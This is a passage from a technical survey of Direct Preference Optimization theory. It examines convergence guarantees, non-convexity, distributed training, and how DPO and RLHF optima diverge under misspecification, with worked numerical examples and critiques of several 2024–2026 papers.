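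They also simulated repeated IPO on preferences from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate responses on several qualities. For each pair among four responses to a prompt, they picked one quality at random and converted the difference in ratings into a preference probability. This gave 118 cyclic sets of preferences and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. Over 3,000 rounds, raising α or λ/τ generally led to larger oscillations in the cyclic sets and more concentrated policies in the others. The simulations apply the closed-form update to four probabilities, without a language model. Picking the quality separately for each pair also makes cycles more likely, so the 118 cases are weak evidence of how often a single group of labellers would produce cyclic preferences.

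## 2025 and 2026: what is guaranteed for neural and other general policies

The convergence rates for tabular and log-linear policies depend on h, the difference of log-ratios, being linear in the parameters. For neural policies h is not linear, and the main guarantee left is that the gradient becomes small. Shi and colleagues prove rates only for tabular policies and leave function approximation to future work.

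### How convexity fails

The softmax denominators of the two responses cancel for a log-linear policy, but usually not for a language model, even if training changes only the last layer. Each token has its own softmax, and once the two responses diverge, their later tokens follow different text and so have different denominators.

A model with one parameter shows the effect. Suppose both responses have two tokens, and θ affects only the second token of the rejected response, which has a logit of θ against a single alternative with a logit of 0. The reference policy has θ = 0. With β = 1, h = −log(2σ(θ)) and the pair's loss is

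log(1 + 2σ(θ))

This loss rises from 0 to log 3 ≈ 1.10 as θ goes from −∞ to ∞. A convex function on the whole line that is bounded above must be constant, so the loss is not convex. If θ were the logit of the whole rejected response, the loss would be log(1 + e^θ), which is convex.

Deeper networks also multiply trainable weights together. If h = ab for weights a and b in successive layers, the loss log(1 + exp(−βab)) has zero gradient at a = b = 0. This stationary point is a saddle, because the loss falls when both weights increase from zero and rises when one increases and the other decreases.

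### A bound on the gradient

Smoothness still gives a guarantee. Suppose that throughout training, for every response y in the data, log π_θ(y|x) has a gradient of length at most G and a second derivative of at most M in absolute value along any direction. Since h contains two such log-probabilities, its gradient has length at most 2G, and its second derivative along any direction is at most 2M in absolute value.

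The Hessian of a pair's loss has one term from the curvature of the log-sigmoid and one from the curvature of h. The first is at most β² · ¼ · (2G)² = β²G², and the second is at most β · 2M, so the loss is L-smooth with

L = β²G² + 2βM

Training from the reference policy starts at a loss of log 2, and the loss cannot fall below 0. After T steps of gradient descent with step size 1/L, the smallest squared gradient norm so far is therefore at most

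2L log 2 / T

With β = 0.1, G = 10 and M = 100, L is 1 + 20 = 21. Guaranteeing a gradient norm of 0.01 then takes about 291,000 steps, each over the whole dataset, and guaranteeing a norm of 0.1 takes about 2,900.

Lowering β to 0.01 reduces L to 2.01 and the first of these figures to about 28,000 steps. But the gradient at the reference policy is at most βG, and this limit also falls, from 1 to 0.1. Reducing the gradient to a hundredth of the limit for each β takes 291,000 steps at β = 0.1 and 2.8 million at β = 0.01.

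The bound does not limit the loss. In the two-token example, suppose the reference policy has θ = 10, so that the second token of the rejected response is almost certain. The loss is then log(1 + σ(θ)/σ(10)), which starts at log 2 with a slope of 0.00002, so the reference policy is already 0.0001-stationary even though the loss can still fall almost to zero. Gradient descent with a step size of 1 needs about 44,000 steps to bring θ near 0, where the loss starts to fall quickly.

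### The slower rate for stochastic gradients

SGD needs two further assumptions: that each batch's gradient is correct on average, and that its expected squared distance from the full gradient is at most some s². With a constant step size η ≤ 1/L, the expected squared gradient norm, averaged over T steps, is at most

2 log 2/(ηT) + Lηs²

The best η for a given T makes this 2s√(2L log 2/T). Weissmann's version, with shrinking steps, has an extra logarithmic factor. The variance assumption follows from the bound on G, because a single pair's gradient has length at most 2βG, so s² is at most 4β²G²/b for a batch of b independent pairs.

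With the same constants and batches of 32, guaranteeing a root-mean-square gradient norm of 0.01 takes about 1.5 billion steps. The number of steps needed to guarantee a norm of ε grows as 1/ε⁴, compared with 1/ε² for the full gradient. The guarantee applies to the average over the run, or equivalently to a step chosen at random, but developers usually keep the last model or the one that does best on held-out data.

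### When the pairs' gradients cancel

The gradient of the empirical loss is zero exactly when

Σ_i σ(−m_i) ∇h_i = 0

Every sigmoid weight is positive, so the vectors ∇h_i can cancel only if they are linearly dependent. If they are independent at every θ, the loss has no finite stationary point. This is a stronger assumption than in the linearised maximum-margin analysis, which used independence only at the starting parameters.

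Independence also makes a small gradient informative, provided that it is not close to failing. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products ∇h_i·∇h_j. If the gradient norm is at most ε, the average sigmoid weight over N pairs is at most

√N ε/(β√λ)

With 10,000 pairs, β = 0.1 and λ = 1, a gradient norm of 0.0001 implies an average weight below 0.1, so most pairs have large margins. In the two-token example, however, λ is 2 × 10⁻⁹ at θ = 10. A single nonzero vector is always linearly independent, but it can be so short that the bound is useless.

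Conflicting labels on the same pair produce linearly dependent gradients. Jiang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, point out that reversing a pair's label changes its gradient only along the direction of ∇h, for any architecture. They protect labellers' privacy by adding randomness along that direction alone. The change is exactly β∇h whatever the margin m, because σ(m) and σ(−m) sum to 1. At m = 0 the gradients for the two labels are equal and opposite, so a pair with equal numbers of both labels contributes no gradient.

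The gradients of different pairs can also cancel at a point that is not a minimum. Suppose two pairs have h₁ = t² + t and h₂ = t² − t for a single parameter t, and the reference policy has t = 0. There, both weights are ½ and the slopes of h₁ and h₂ are 1 and −1, so the total gradient is zero. But with β = 0.1, the reference policy is a local maximum of the average loss, which is 0.693 at t = 0 and 0.350 at t = ±3. Full gradient descent started at the reference policy stays there. SGD on one pair at a time moves away at the first step, because neither pair's own gradient is zero.

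### Distributed training

Preference data may be held by several parties that cannot pool it, such as hospitals bound by privacy rules. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, 2026) analyses DPO in this setting. In each round, a server sends the current parameters to S of N clients. Each of these S clients takes E steps of SGD on its own preference pairs, and the server averages the results.

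Jiang's policy is log-linear at each token, which leaves the loss non-convex for whole responses. For responses of H tokens the smoothness constant is

L = (β²C + 2β)ζ²H

where ζ² bounds the mean squared gradient of one token's log-probability and C allows for correlation between tokens. This is the generic constant with G² = Cζ²H and M = ζ²H. However, Jiang bounds G² on average over responses that the policy itself generates, while the DPO loss uses fixed responses from a dataset. In a fixed response, the gradients of all the tokens can point the same way, and G² can then grow as H². For a response of 500 tokens, this could make the first term of L up to 500 times as large.

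The main theorem bounds the expected squared gradient norm, averaged over R rounds, by

2(L₀ − L*)/(ηER) + 8Lηs²/S + 16L²η²Eκ² + 16L²η²E²s²/S

L₀ is the starting loss, L* is its lower limit, and κ² bounds the average squared difference between a client's gradient and the overall gradient. The first term shrinks with more training, and the terms with s² shrink when more clients take part. The term with κ² represents client drift, which occurs because each client's local steps move towards that client's own optimum.

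For example, suppose two clients hold labels for the same pair, with β = 1. Labellers at the first prefer y₁ half the time, and labellers at the second prefer it 99% of the time. The clients' separate optima are at margins of 0 and 4.60, while the average loss is lowest at 1.07. If each client trains to its own optimum in every round, the server's average is always 2.30. The gradient of the average loss with respect to the margin is 0.16 there, so the process converges to a point that is not stationary.

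Jiang's proof does not establish the drift term as stated. It derives 2κ², which does not depend on the step size η, and then replaces it with terms that vanish as η shrinks. This replacement is invalid for small η. The proof supports convergence to a squared gradient norm of about 2κ².

When every client takes part, a standard argument repairs the result. The average of the clients' gradients at their common starting point equals the overall gradient, so differences between clients matter only after their parameters have drifted apart. When only some clients take part, choosing them at random adds noise of order LηEκ²/S, which the theorem omits.

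Two further theorems have the same kind of conclusion. If clients start from parameters up to q rounds old, the bound gains a term proportional to ηq, assuming the parameters move only a limited amount between rounds. If clients average with their neighbours without a server, the noise and drift terms are divided by a measure of how well the network is connected. For five clients, this measure is 0.24 in a chain and 1 when all are linked to each other. The proof for the serverless case omits a noise term proportional to η, but including it would not change the overall rate of 1/√R at the recommended step size.

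Jiang also states a lower bound, that no algorithm can in general avoid an error of order Eκ²/S. The construction uses quadratic losses instead of DPO losses, and half the clients pull one way and half the other. The bound cannot hold when all the clients take part, because in this construction the average then reaches the exact minimum in a single round if each client takes one noiseless step of size 1.

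The experiments used five clients with 120 pairs each and DistilGPT-2, which has 82 million parameters. On preferences from Reddit, the final stationarity gap after 80 rounds was about 0.87 with one local step per round, 0.096 with three and 0.039 with six. Jiang attributes the smaller gap to the extra computation, since drift is negligible at such a small learning rate. The experiment supports the first term of the bound but does not test the drift term.

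### A fixed margin and bounded parameters

In an appendix, Yang and colleagues state a convergence result for their constrained alternative to DPO. Their loss subtracts a fixed amount from each pair's margin and reduces to the DPO loss when that amount is zero. They assume that the loss is smooth (its gradient is Lipschitz) and that the parameters stay in a bounded set, and conclude that gradient descent converges to a stationary point. They give a rate only when the log-ratios are linear in the parameters, in which case the gap to the lowest loss falls as 1/T.

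A fixed shift in the margin leaves L unchanged, because the bounds on the sigmoid and its derivative hold at every margin. But it raises the starting loss above log 2. Their shift is

γ(1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x))

with γ = 0.25 in the main experiments. If a response has a reference probability of e⁻⁵⁰, which is not unusual for a long text, this formula gives a shift above 10²¹, and the guaranteed number of steps grows in proportion.

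Yang and colleagues suggest keeping the weights in the bounded set by clipping or projecting them, as Nika and colleagues did for log-linear policies. Gradient descent can then stop at a boundary point where the gradient is not zero, and such a point is stationary only for the constrained problem. Without clipping or projection, the boundedness assumption may fail, because unanimous labels can push the weights towards infinity.

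Elsewhere in the paper, Yang and colleagues argue that gradient descent reaches the global optimum because their loss is convex in log-probabilities. But gradient descent updates θ, and a loss that is convex in log-probabilities need not be convex in θ. In the two-token example, the loss is convex in h but not in θ.

### A linear rate for trained unembeddings

DPO has a stronger guarantee when training adjusts only the unembeddings, the vectors that turn a hidden embedding into logits. A NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, *The Role of Preference Data and Unembeddings in the Convergence Rate of DPO*, proves a linear rate for gradient descent on a finite dataset. It assumes that the preferences come from a reward that is linear in the representations of prompts and responses. The loss converges to its optimum, and the learned reward differences converge to the true ones. With finite data, the learned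 differences can match the true ones exactly only if the observed win rates match the true probabilities.

The rate depends on how varied the prompt embeddings are and on the comparison graph, which has a point for each response and a line between each pair that was compared. The Hessian formula explains why. If each response has its own unembedding W_y and the prompt embedding e(x) is fixed, the logit W_y·e(x) is linear in the parameters, so h is linear and the loss is convex. For one prompt, the curvature is then proportional to the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that records which responses labellers compared.

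The algebraic connectivity of a connected graph is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of its Laplacian. The largest eigenvalue is at most twice the largest number of comparisons involving any one response. The ratio of these two eigenvalues limits how fast gradient descent converges. The table shows this effect for ten responses to one prompt when all margins are near zero.

| Comparisons | Pairs | Algebraic connectivity | Most comparisons per response | Steps to shrink the error by a factor of e |
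|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 9 | 0.098 | 2 | about 40 |
| One response against all others | 9 | 1 | 9 | about 10 |
| Every pair | 45 | 10 | 9 | 1 |

The chain and the star both use nine pairs and connect all the responses, but the star is about four times as fast.

This result covers the loss and the reward differences. It does not make the unembeddings unique, because adding the same vector to every unembedding shifts all the logits for a prompt equally and leaves the policy unchanged. The guarantee also depends on fixed embeddings. If training changes the embeddings too, h contains products of parameters and the loss is no longer convex in general.

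### A claim of a unique stationary point

Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Imbuing Large Language Models with Bidirectional Logic for Robust Chain Repair*, make a much stronger claim. They use DPO to train a model to fill in faulty steps in mathematical reasoning and programs, with pairs in which a proof checker or Python accepts one candidate and rejects the other. An appendix lemma states that if the reference policy gives every response positive probability, the DPO loss has a unique stationary point in θ, where the policy is supposed to be the RLHF optimum for a reward of 1 for accepted responses and 0 for the rest.

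The proof shows only that the RLHF objective has a unique optimal distribution. Many parameter settings can produce the same distribution. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes θ but not the outputs, so if a network with distinct hidden units has one stationary point, it has others. A restricted policy class may also not contain the optimal distribution. The loss may also have stationary points that are not optimal, such as the saddle at a = b = 0.

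The labels also don't fit the Bradley–Terry model. With rewards of 1 and 0, the model gives an accepted response a 73% chance of being preferred to a rejected one, but the checker's labels always favour the accepted response. At the policy in the lemma, every pair has a margin of 1 and a sigmoid weight of 0.27. For a tabular policy, raising the logits of all accepted responses and lowering those of all rejected ones increases every margin and so lowers the loss that Cheng and colleagues minimise. The policy in the lemma is therefore not a stationary point of that loss, which has no stationary point at all for a tabular policy.

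Their next proposition gives SGD a 1/√T rate for the gap between the loss and its value at this supposed stationary point. The proof uses the theory of smooth, possibly non-convex functions, but that theory bounds the gradient norm, not the loss gap. A rate for the loss gap requires a further assumption, such as convexity or the PL condition.

### How the assumptions compare with practice

Log-probabilities of long responses vary widely. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Yang and colleagues found that the difference between log π_ref(y_w|x) and log π_ref(y_l|x) had a standard deviation of about 47 across pairs. Smoothness requires bounded derivatives, not bounded values, so this spread does not by itself violate it. The gradient of one token's log-probability with respect to the logits has length at most √2, however improbable the token is.

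The difficulty comes from the layers below. In the example with h = ab, the curvature of the loss at b = 0 in the direction of b is β²a²/4. This grows without limit as a grows, so no single L covers the whole parameter space. The generic bound applies only while the bounds G and M hold along the training path, and nobody has proved such bounds for a transformer trained with DPO. Jiang notes that an extension to transformers would require controlling the Hessian's structure.

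Low-rank adapters introduce products of parameters even when the original model has none. They freeze a weight matrix W and add a trained product BA of two thin matrices. If Γ is the gradient with respect to W, the gradients with respect to B and A are ΓAᵀ and BᵀΓ. Both can be zero when Γ is not, so a stationary point for the adapter need not be one for the full model. The standard initialisation, with B zero and A random, avoids the obvious stationary point at B = A = 0. Jiang leaves the analysis of adapters to future work.

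These theorems also don't cover Adam, because they assume the same step size for every parameter. Jiang lists Adam as an open problem, although the experiments that accompany the theory used AdamW, a variant with weight decay, and clipped gradients to a maximum length. The stochastic rate assumes that a batch's gradient is correct on average, which may not hold after clipping.

Finally, real runs are short. Cheng and colleagues trained with DPO for one pass over about 312,000 pairs in batches of 32, or roughly 9,750 steps. With the illustrative constants β = 0.1, G = 10 and M = 100, the stochastic bound after these steps guarantees a root-mean-square gradient norm of at most 0.20. The norm at the reference policy is at most 1 and may already be below 0.20, in which case the guarantee adds nothing. Their learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷. If they used Adam for this stage, as they did for the preceding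 fine-tuning, each parameter could move by only about 0.005 in total, so how the loss behaves as parameters go to infinity has little direct bearing on such a run.

A single pass has one theoretical advantage. If the pairs are independent draws, each new batch gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the population loss, so the stochastic guarantee applies to that loss. From the second pass onwards, the policy has already trained on the pairs, so the guarantee applies instead to the empirical loss, whose gradient can shrink because the policy has memorised the labels.

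## Whether a stationary point of DPO solves the RLHF problem

DPO is equivalent to RLHF under four conditions. Reaching a stationary point of the DPO loss meets only one of them, and only if that point is a global minimum. The other three concern the labels, the policy class and the comparisons. If the policy class is too small to express the true reward, even the global minimum can score worse on the RLHF objective than the reference policy.

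### A projection onto the rewards a policy can express

Let p be the probability that labellers prefer one response in a pair to the other, and let q = σ(m) be the probability that the policy's margin predicts. The pair's expected loss splits into two parts:

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p) is the entropy of the label, which training cannot change. The second part, KL(p ‖ q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)), is zero only when the prediction is right. If pair i appears n_i times in the data, DPO therefore minimises

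Σ_i n_i KL(p_i ‖ q_i)

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* describes DPO as a projection. Among the implicit rewards that the policy class can express, DPO picks the one whose predictions are closest to the true preferences, with each pair weighted by how often labellers compared it. If the class can express the true reward, every prediction can match the true preferences, and the counts do not matter. Otherwise some predictions must be wrong, and the counts determine which ones.

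This divergence puts the true distribution first, so most researchers would call it forward KL, although the same paper calls it "reverse". RLHF puts the target second, since its objective equals β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). Forward KL penalises a model for giving little probability to outcomes that are likely under the target, while reverse KL penalises it for giving probability to outcomes that are unlikely under the target. The two have the same minimiser when the class contains the target, and generally different ones otherwise.

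DPO's divergence compares distributions over labels and RLHF's compares distributions over responses, but this difference disappears in a version of DPO with larger comparisons. If β = 1 and labellers pick a favourite from K responses drawn from the reference policy, the loss approaches KL(π* ‖ π) plus a constant as K grows. KL(π* ‖ π) is the RLHF divergence with its arguments swapped. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) contrasted these two directions of the divergence in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*.

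### A global minimum that lowers the reward

The misspecification paper gives an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to exp θ, exp(−θ) and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, so it is uniform and has an expected reward of 2.

This class forces C's implicit reward to lie halfway between those of A and B, although C's true reward is the lowest. With β = 10, the implicit reward margins are 20θ for A over B, 10θ for A over C and −10θ for B over C. The true differences in reward are −1, 1 and 2, which would require θ = −0.05, 0.1 and −0.2 respectively, so no single θ fits all three pairs. The table shows the resulting policies with unlimited Bradley–Terry labels.

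| Method and comparisons | θ | Expected reward | RLHF objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with the true reward | −0.053 | 2.018 | 2.0088 |
| DPO, all pairs equally often | −0.043 | 2.014 | 2.0085 |
| DPO, only A with B | −0.050 | 2.017 | 2.0087 |
| DPO, only A with C | 0.100 | 1.968 | 1.935 |
| DPO, only B with C | −0.200 | 2.073 | 1.941 |

The policy is log-linear, so the DPO loss is convex. The value of θ for DPO in each row is the only stationary point of that row's loss, so optimisation succeeded in every row. But training on A and C alone makes the policy favour A over the better response B and lowers expected reward below the reference policy's. Training on B and C alone raises expected reward, but it moves the policy so far from the reference that the KL penalty outweighs the gain.

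These failures occur only when some pairs are compared much more often than others. If the other two pairs are equally common, DPO moves θ the wrong way only when comparisons of A with C make up more than about 65% of the data. The paper's setup draws both responses from the reference policy, which here would make all three pairs equally common. DPO then achieves 96% of the improvement in the RLHF objective that is possible within the class.

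The near agreement has a general explanation. When β is large, the RLHF optimum stays close to the reference policy, and the paper approximates it by

θ* ≈ θ_ref + (1/β) F⁻¹ E[r(x, y) ∇log π_ref(y|x)]

where F is the Fisher information matrix, the average of ∇log π_ref ∇log π_refᵀ. This is one step of natural policy gradient, a standard reinforcement-learning method. It also equals a least-squares fit of the reward on the policy's gradients over responses from the reference policy. When reward differences are small enough for the sigmoid to be nearly straight, DPO on pairs from the reference policy computes the same fit. In the example, both approximations give θ = −0.05.

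### Offsets that absorb the misfit

The paper's remedy, AuxDPO, gives each response an extra number δ(x, y). The loss adds it to the implicit reward, but the final policy does not use it. The offsets must satisfy

E[δ(x, y) ∇log π_ref(y|x)] = 0

where the average is over responses from the reference policy. By the approximation above, adding such an offset to the reward leaves the RLHF optimum unchanged, so the offsets can account for the part of the reward that the policy class cannot express.

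In the example, the constraint requires A and B to have the same offset. Raising that offset by 1.5 relative to C's lets θ = −0.05 fit all three preference probabilities exactly, however often each pair is compared. The method still needs comparisons that connect all the responses. If labellers compare only A with C, every value of θ fits the data with a suitable offset.

The researchers prove that, for large β, AuxDPO recovers the RLHF optimum up to a small error, but their practical algorithm departs from this theory. It assigns two offsets to each of n training pairs, and they note that n is typically far smaller than the number of parameters. The 2n gradients are then generally linearly independent, so only zero offsets satisfy the constraint exactly, and enforcing it would reduce AuxDPO to DPO. For large models, the researchers instead penalise violations within each batch and keep the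 offsets away from zero.

In the experiments, AuxDPO did better than DPO in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and training data. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to the starting model, in per cent, after training on the general UltraFeedback dataset. Accuracy here means how often the better response gets the higher score.

| Model and benchmark | DPO | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, RewardBench 2 | 14.3 | 32.4 |
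| Llama 3.2 1B, RewardBench 2 | 14.1 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, RewardBench 2 | −8.2 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Pro | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU-Pro | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, MMLU-Pro | 11.3 | 22.2 |

When training used part of the benchmark, AuxDPO's gains over DPO were 6 to 11 points. The 8-billion-parameter model was also tested on answering MMLU-Pro questions directly. It got 25.4% correct before training. After training on UltraFeedback, it got 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. The advantage was large when training adjusted only the last layer or a small adapter, as one would expect if a restricted policy class were the cause. But the offsets in these experiments were not the ones in the theorem, so they may have helped in some other way, for example by regularising the loss.

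### Which of the two model classes is wrong

The example compares DPO with a form of RLHF that knows the true reward. In practice, RLHF has to fit a reward model, and the class of reward models may also be too small. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., 2026) treats these cases separately. It assumes unlimited data and exact optimisation, and judges each policy by the RLHF objective for the true reward.

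| Reward class contains the true reward | Policy class contains π* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods find π* |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best policy in the class; DPO may find a worse one |
| No | Yes | DPO finds π*; RLHF may find a worse policy |
| No | No | Either method can be better |

When the reward class and the policy class are both misspecified, RLHF and DPO agree if the reward class contains exactly the implicit rewards of the policy class, up to amounts that depend only on the prompt. RLHF would then fail in the three-response example as DPO does. If its reward model also had to place C halfway between A and B, and the data compared only A with C, it would fit rewards of 1, −1 and 0 for A, B and C. The best policy for those rewards at β = 10 has θ = 0.1, the same as DPO's. RLHF's advantage in the example therefore comes from having a richer reward class than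 policy class.

Nika and colleagues' results are more favourable to DPO when the reward is outside the linear class. Their bound for RLHF then includes an extra approximation error that more data cannot remove, while their bound for DPO includes an extra term that compares the best available policy with the ideal one. They argue that tuning β can keep this term small. This fits the third row of the table if the policy class is rich enough to contain π*. But, as with their statistical bounds, the difference between the methods disappears when both reduce to the same logistic regression.

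Tuning β does not always help either. In the three-response example with only A and C compared, the fitted rewards are 1, −1 and 0 for every β. As β approaches zero, the policy's probability of answering A approaches 1, so its expected true reward approaches 2, one point below the best possible.

### Why the policy may be the harder thing to learn

Shi and colleagues argue that the second row, with a correct reward class and a restricted policy class, is the more common situation. A reward model only has to score complete responses. A language model has to choose each token, so it must also account for how the response is likely to continue. For a response that is still incomplete, π* multiplies the reference probability of the next token by exp(q*/β), where

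q* = β log E[exp(r/β)]

and the average is over the reference policy's completions after that token.

Suppose β = 1 and a response has reward 1 if it ends well and 0 otherwise. The reference policy ends well 90% of the time after opening word A and 10% of the time after opening word B. The values of q* are 0.93 for A and 0.16 for B, so π* multiplies the reference policy's odds of A over B by about 2.2, whereas a reward model can ignore the opening word.

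They turn this into a statistical result for a task with two tokens. The reward depends on only k of d features of the first token, while the q* that DPO must learn can depend on all of them. With n comparisons, a reward model fitted by searching for the best set of k features has a squared error of order k log d / n. Any estimator for the DPO model has an error of at least order d/n. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, these two rates differ by a factor of about 14, ignoring constants.

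The proved advantage relies on a search that is generally impractical. For a computationally efficient estimator, the bound on the reward model's error is of order √(k log d / n). The lower bound for DPO, of order d/n, holds only when n is at least of order d², and in that range it is smaller than √(k log d / n). The theorem therefore does not establish an advantage for the efficient estimator. It also assumes that both methods are given the parameters for the second token.

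Experiments on GPT-2-large matched the table. The researchers used an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. They restricted the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its output head and last block. With the true reward and a restricted policy, RLHF did better than online DPO. With a restricted reward model and a full policy, it did worse. RLHF also did worse when both were restricted, which the researchers attribute to the weakness of their reward model.

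### Sampling pairs to align the two gradients

The misspecification example suggests choosing the pairs so that DPO moves towards the RLHF optimum. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, designed a sampler for this purpose. They start by writing the two gradients in similar forms. For a pair with true reward difference Δr,

∇J = (1/2β) E[(Δr − m)∇m], with both responses drawn from π

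−∇L = E[(σ(Δr) − σ(m))∇m], with pairs drawn from the sampler

Both push each margin towards Δr, but the sigmoid changes how strongly each pair counts. PILAF corrects this with the cancellation that Shi, Zhou and Du used to speed up tabular DPO, drawing pairs with probability proportional to π(y|x)π(y′|x)/σ′(m). The theorem states, for suitable weights on the prompts, that

∇L = −(β/Z̄)∇J + T₂

where Z̄ is a positive normalising constant and T₂ is of second order in the errors Δr − m. If rewards lie between −R and R and the gradient of the implicit reward has length at most G, then

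‖T₂‖ ≤ 0.1(1 + e^(2R)) (G/Z̄) E[(Δr − m)²]

The theorem has a direct consequence for stationary points. If ∇L = 0 while the sampler uses the current policy, then ∇J = (Z̄/β)T₂, so

‖∇J‖ ≤ 0.1(1 + e^(2R)) (G/β) E[(Δr − m)²]

The policy is therefore nearly stationary for the RLHF objective if its margins are nearly correct on its own responses. With R = 1 and a mean squared error of 0.01, the right-hand side is about 0.008 times G/β, where G bounds the gradient of log π. With R = 5, it is about 22 times G/β, which is too large to be informative.

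A restricted policy class can keep the errors from shrinking. In the three-response example, the DPO gradient under PILAF sampling vanishes at θ ≈ −0.045, which is slightly closer to the RLHF optimum of −0.053 than the stationary point under uniform sampling, and well away from the harmful value of 0.1. Shi and colleagues prove that, for some rewards and policy classes, PILAF sampling does not improve on ordinary DPO. They also found that RLHF clearly outperformed online DPO when the rewards were multiplied by larger factors, as expected from the growth of T₂.

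Even if the gradients matched exactly, DPO would share the weaknesses of the RLHF objective J. J is not concave for a neural policy, and a softmax policy can have a tiny gradient far from the optimum. Feng and colleagues prove a stronger result only when the policy class contains the optimum and the DPO estimate converges to it. The shortfall in J is then of order d/n, where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of preference pairs.

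Their experiments used β = 0.1 and a reward model to label Llama-3.1-8B's responses to prompts from Anthropic's dialogue dataset. The practical sampler is a mixture like the one Shi, Zhou and Du used for language models. In half of the pairs, both responses come from the current policy.

| Setting | Sampler | Reward | KL from reference | RLHF objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pairs each round | Current policy | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 |
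| New pairs each round | PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 |
| New pairs each step | Current policy | −4.96 | 21.50 | −7.11 |
| New pairs each step | PILAF | −4.88 | 15.42 | −6.42 |

Most of the improvement in the objective came from a smaller KL divergence. With new pairs each round, PILAF matched the other samplers' final rewards after about 40% less training, though generating each pair took 1.5 times as many forward passes. The same reward model supplied the labels and the final scores, so the experiment tests how well the methods optimise that reward, not how well they match human preferences.

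### When the loss falls but the rejected response stays ahead

Yang and colleagues raise a different objection, which applies even to an unrestricted policy. Let a be log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x), and let a_ref be its value under the reference policy. If a_ref is negative, any policy with a between a_ref and 0 has a lower loss on the pair than the reference policy but still gives the rejected response the higher probability. They call the set of such policies the undesirable solution space and argue that DPO can get stuck there because the sigmoid weight shrinks as a approaches zero.

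Suppose a_ref = −50 and β = 0.1. When the two responses become equally likely, the margin is 5 and the loss is already close to zero. For an isolated pair under gradient flow, reaching this margin takes about 18 times as long as reaching a margin of 2. A developer who watched only the loss could easily stop training too early.

Whether a run that ends inside the undesirable space is undertrained or has reached a different optimum depends on the labels. If every labeller prefers y_w, an isolated pair's margin grows without limit, so the run has not finished. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with a true reward difference of 2, the population loss is lowest at a = −50 + 2/0.1 = −30, which is the RLHF optimum and lies inside the undesirable space.

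Neither case shows that DPO and RLHF have different optima for the same Bradley–Terry labels, because Yang and colleagues' proof that they differ relies on one-sided labels. In the second case, reducing β would bring the policy into agreement with the labellers under either method.

The measurements fit the explanation of slow training. During runs from deliberately misaligned reference policies, the share of pairs in the undesirable space started at zero, rose as margins began to grow, and then fell as some margins crossed zero. Under DPO, many margins were still just below zero at the end, but a finite run cannot show that they would have stayed there.

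For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the RLHF optimum is reported to prefer the rejected response in 45.5% of pairs. This figure depends heavily on the scale of the reward. At β = 0.1, the average correction Δr/β was only 0.20, which implies an average reward difference of 0.02 and a preference of 50.5% under the Bradley–Terry model. If the true difference were 2, 88% of labellers would agree and the correction would be 20. The share of pairs in which the optimum prefers the rejected response would then fall to about 30%, assuming a roughly normal spread of a_ref.

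The measure also depends on length. The probability of a whole response tends to shrink with every added token, so a long preferred answer can be less probable than a short rejected one even if the policy usually writes good answers. A negative value of a concerns only two particular texts, so it does not by itself show that the policy produces bad responses.

### Responses that the comparisons rarely include

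The projection describes errors on compared pairs, but a policy can also do badly on responses that were never compared. Song, Swamy and colleagues (*The Importance of Online Data*, 2024) constructed an implicit reward that is close to the true reward on average but whose policy is far from the reference in KL divergence. They argue that DPO needs global coverage, meaning that no policy in the class gives any response more than a fixed multiple C of its reference probability.

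For example, suppose two good responses each have a reference probability of almost one half, and a gibberish response has one of one in a million. All three have the same true reward, and β = 0.1. If a policy's implicit reward overestimates the gibberish by 2, the policy multiplies the gibberish's odds by e^20, or about 485 million, and produces it 99.8% of the time. If pairs are sampled from the reference policy, gibberish appears in only about two pairs per million, so the mean squared error in the reward margins is about 0.000008.

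A gradient test would barely detect the problem. For a tabular policy, the pairs that contain gibberish contribute less than 3 × 10⁻⁷ to the norm of the population gradient, regardless of the policy's margins on them. An actual dataset of 100,000 pairs would probably contain no gibberish, and in that case its gradient would carry no information about this error.

RLHF can fail in the same way if its reward model makes the same error, but developers can limit its reward separately. With rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy multiplies any response's probability by at most e^10, or about 22,000, so it produces the gibberish at most 2.2% of the time. DPO's implicit reward has no such limit. Fresh samples from the policy would also reveal the gibberish as soon as it became common.

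*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) builds a stronger limit into the loss by replacing log t in the DPO margin with log t + t, where t = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). This corresponds to adding a χ² penalty to the KL penalty. In the example, the same reward error of 2 would then raise the gibberish's probability only about 18-fold, to less than one in 50,000.

These examples show that bad policies can have low loss, but not that DPO training will reach them. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* makes this criticism of the construction by Song and colleagues. Gradient descent on a tabular policy would leave the gibberish's logit almost unchanged, while a network with shared parameters could raise it by accident. The same paper shows that DPO can lower the reward even with global coverage. In its three-response example, no policy can give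 any response more than three times its reference probability.

### When the conditions nearly hold

Small violations of the conditions need not cause large losses. Suppose that, for every two responses to a prompt, the policy's margin is within η of the true difference in reward. Writing π* as π multiplied by the exponential of the error and bounding the resulting KL divergence gives

J(π*) − J(π) = β KL(π ‖ π*) ≤ η²/(8β)

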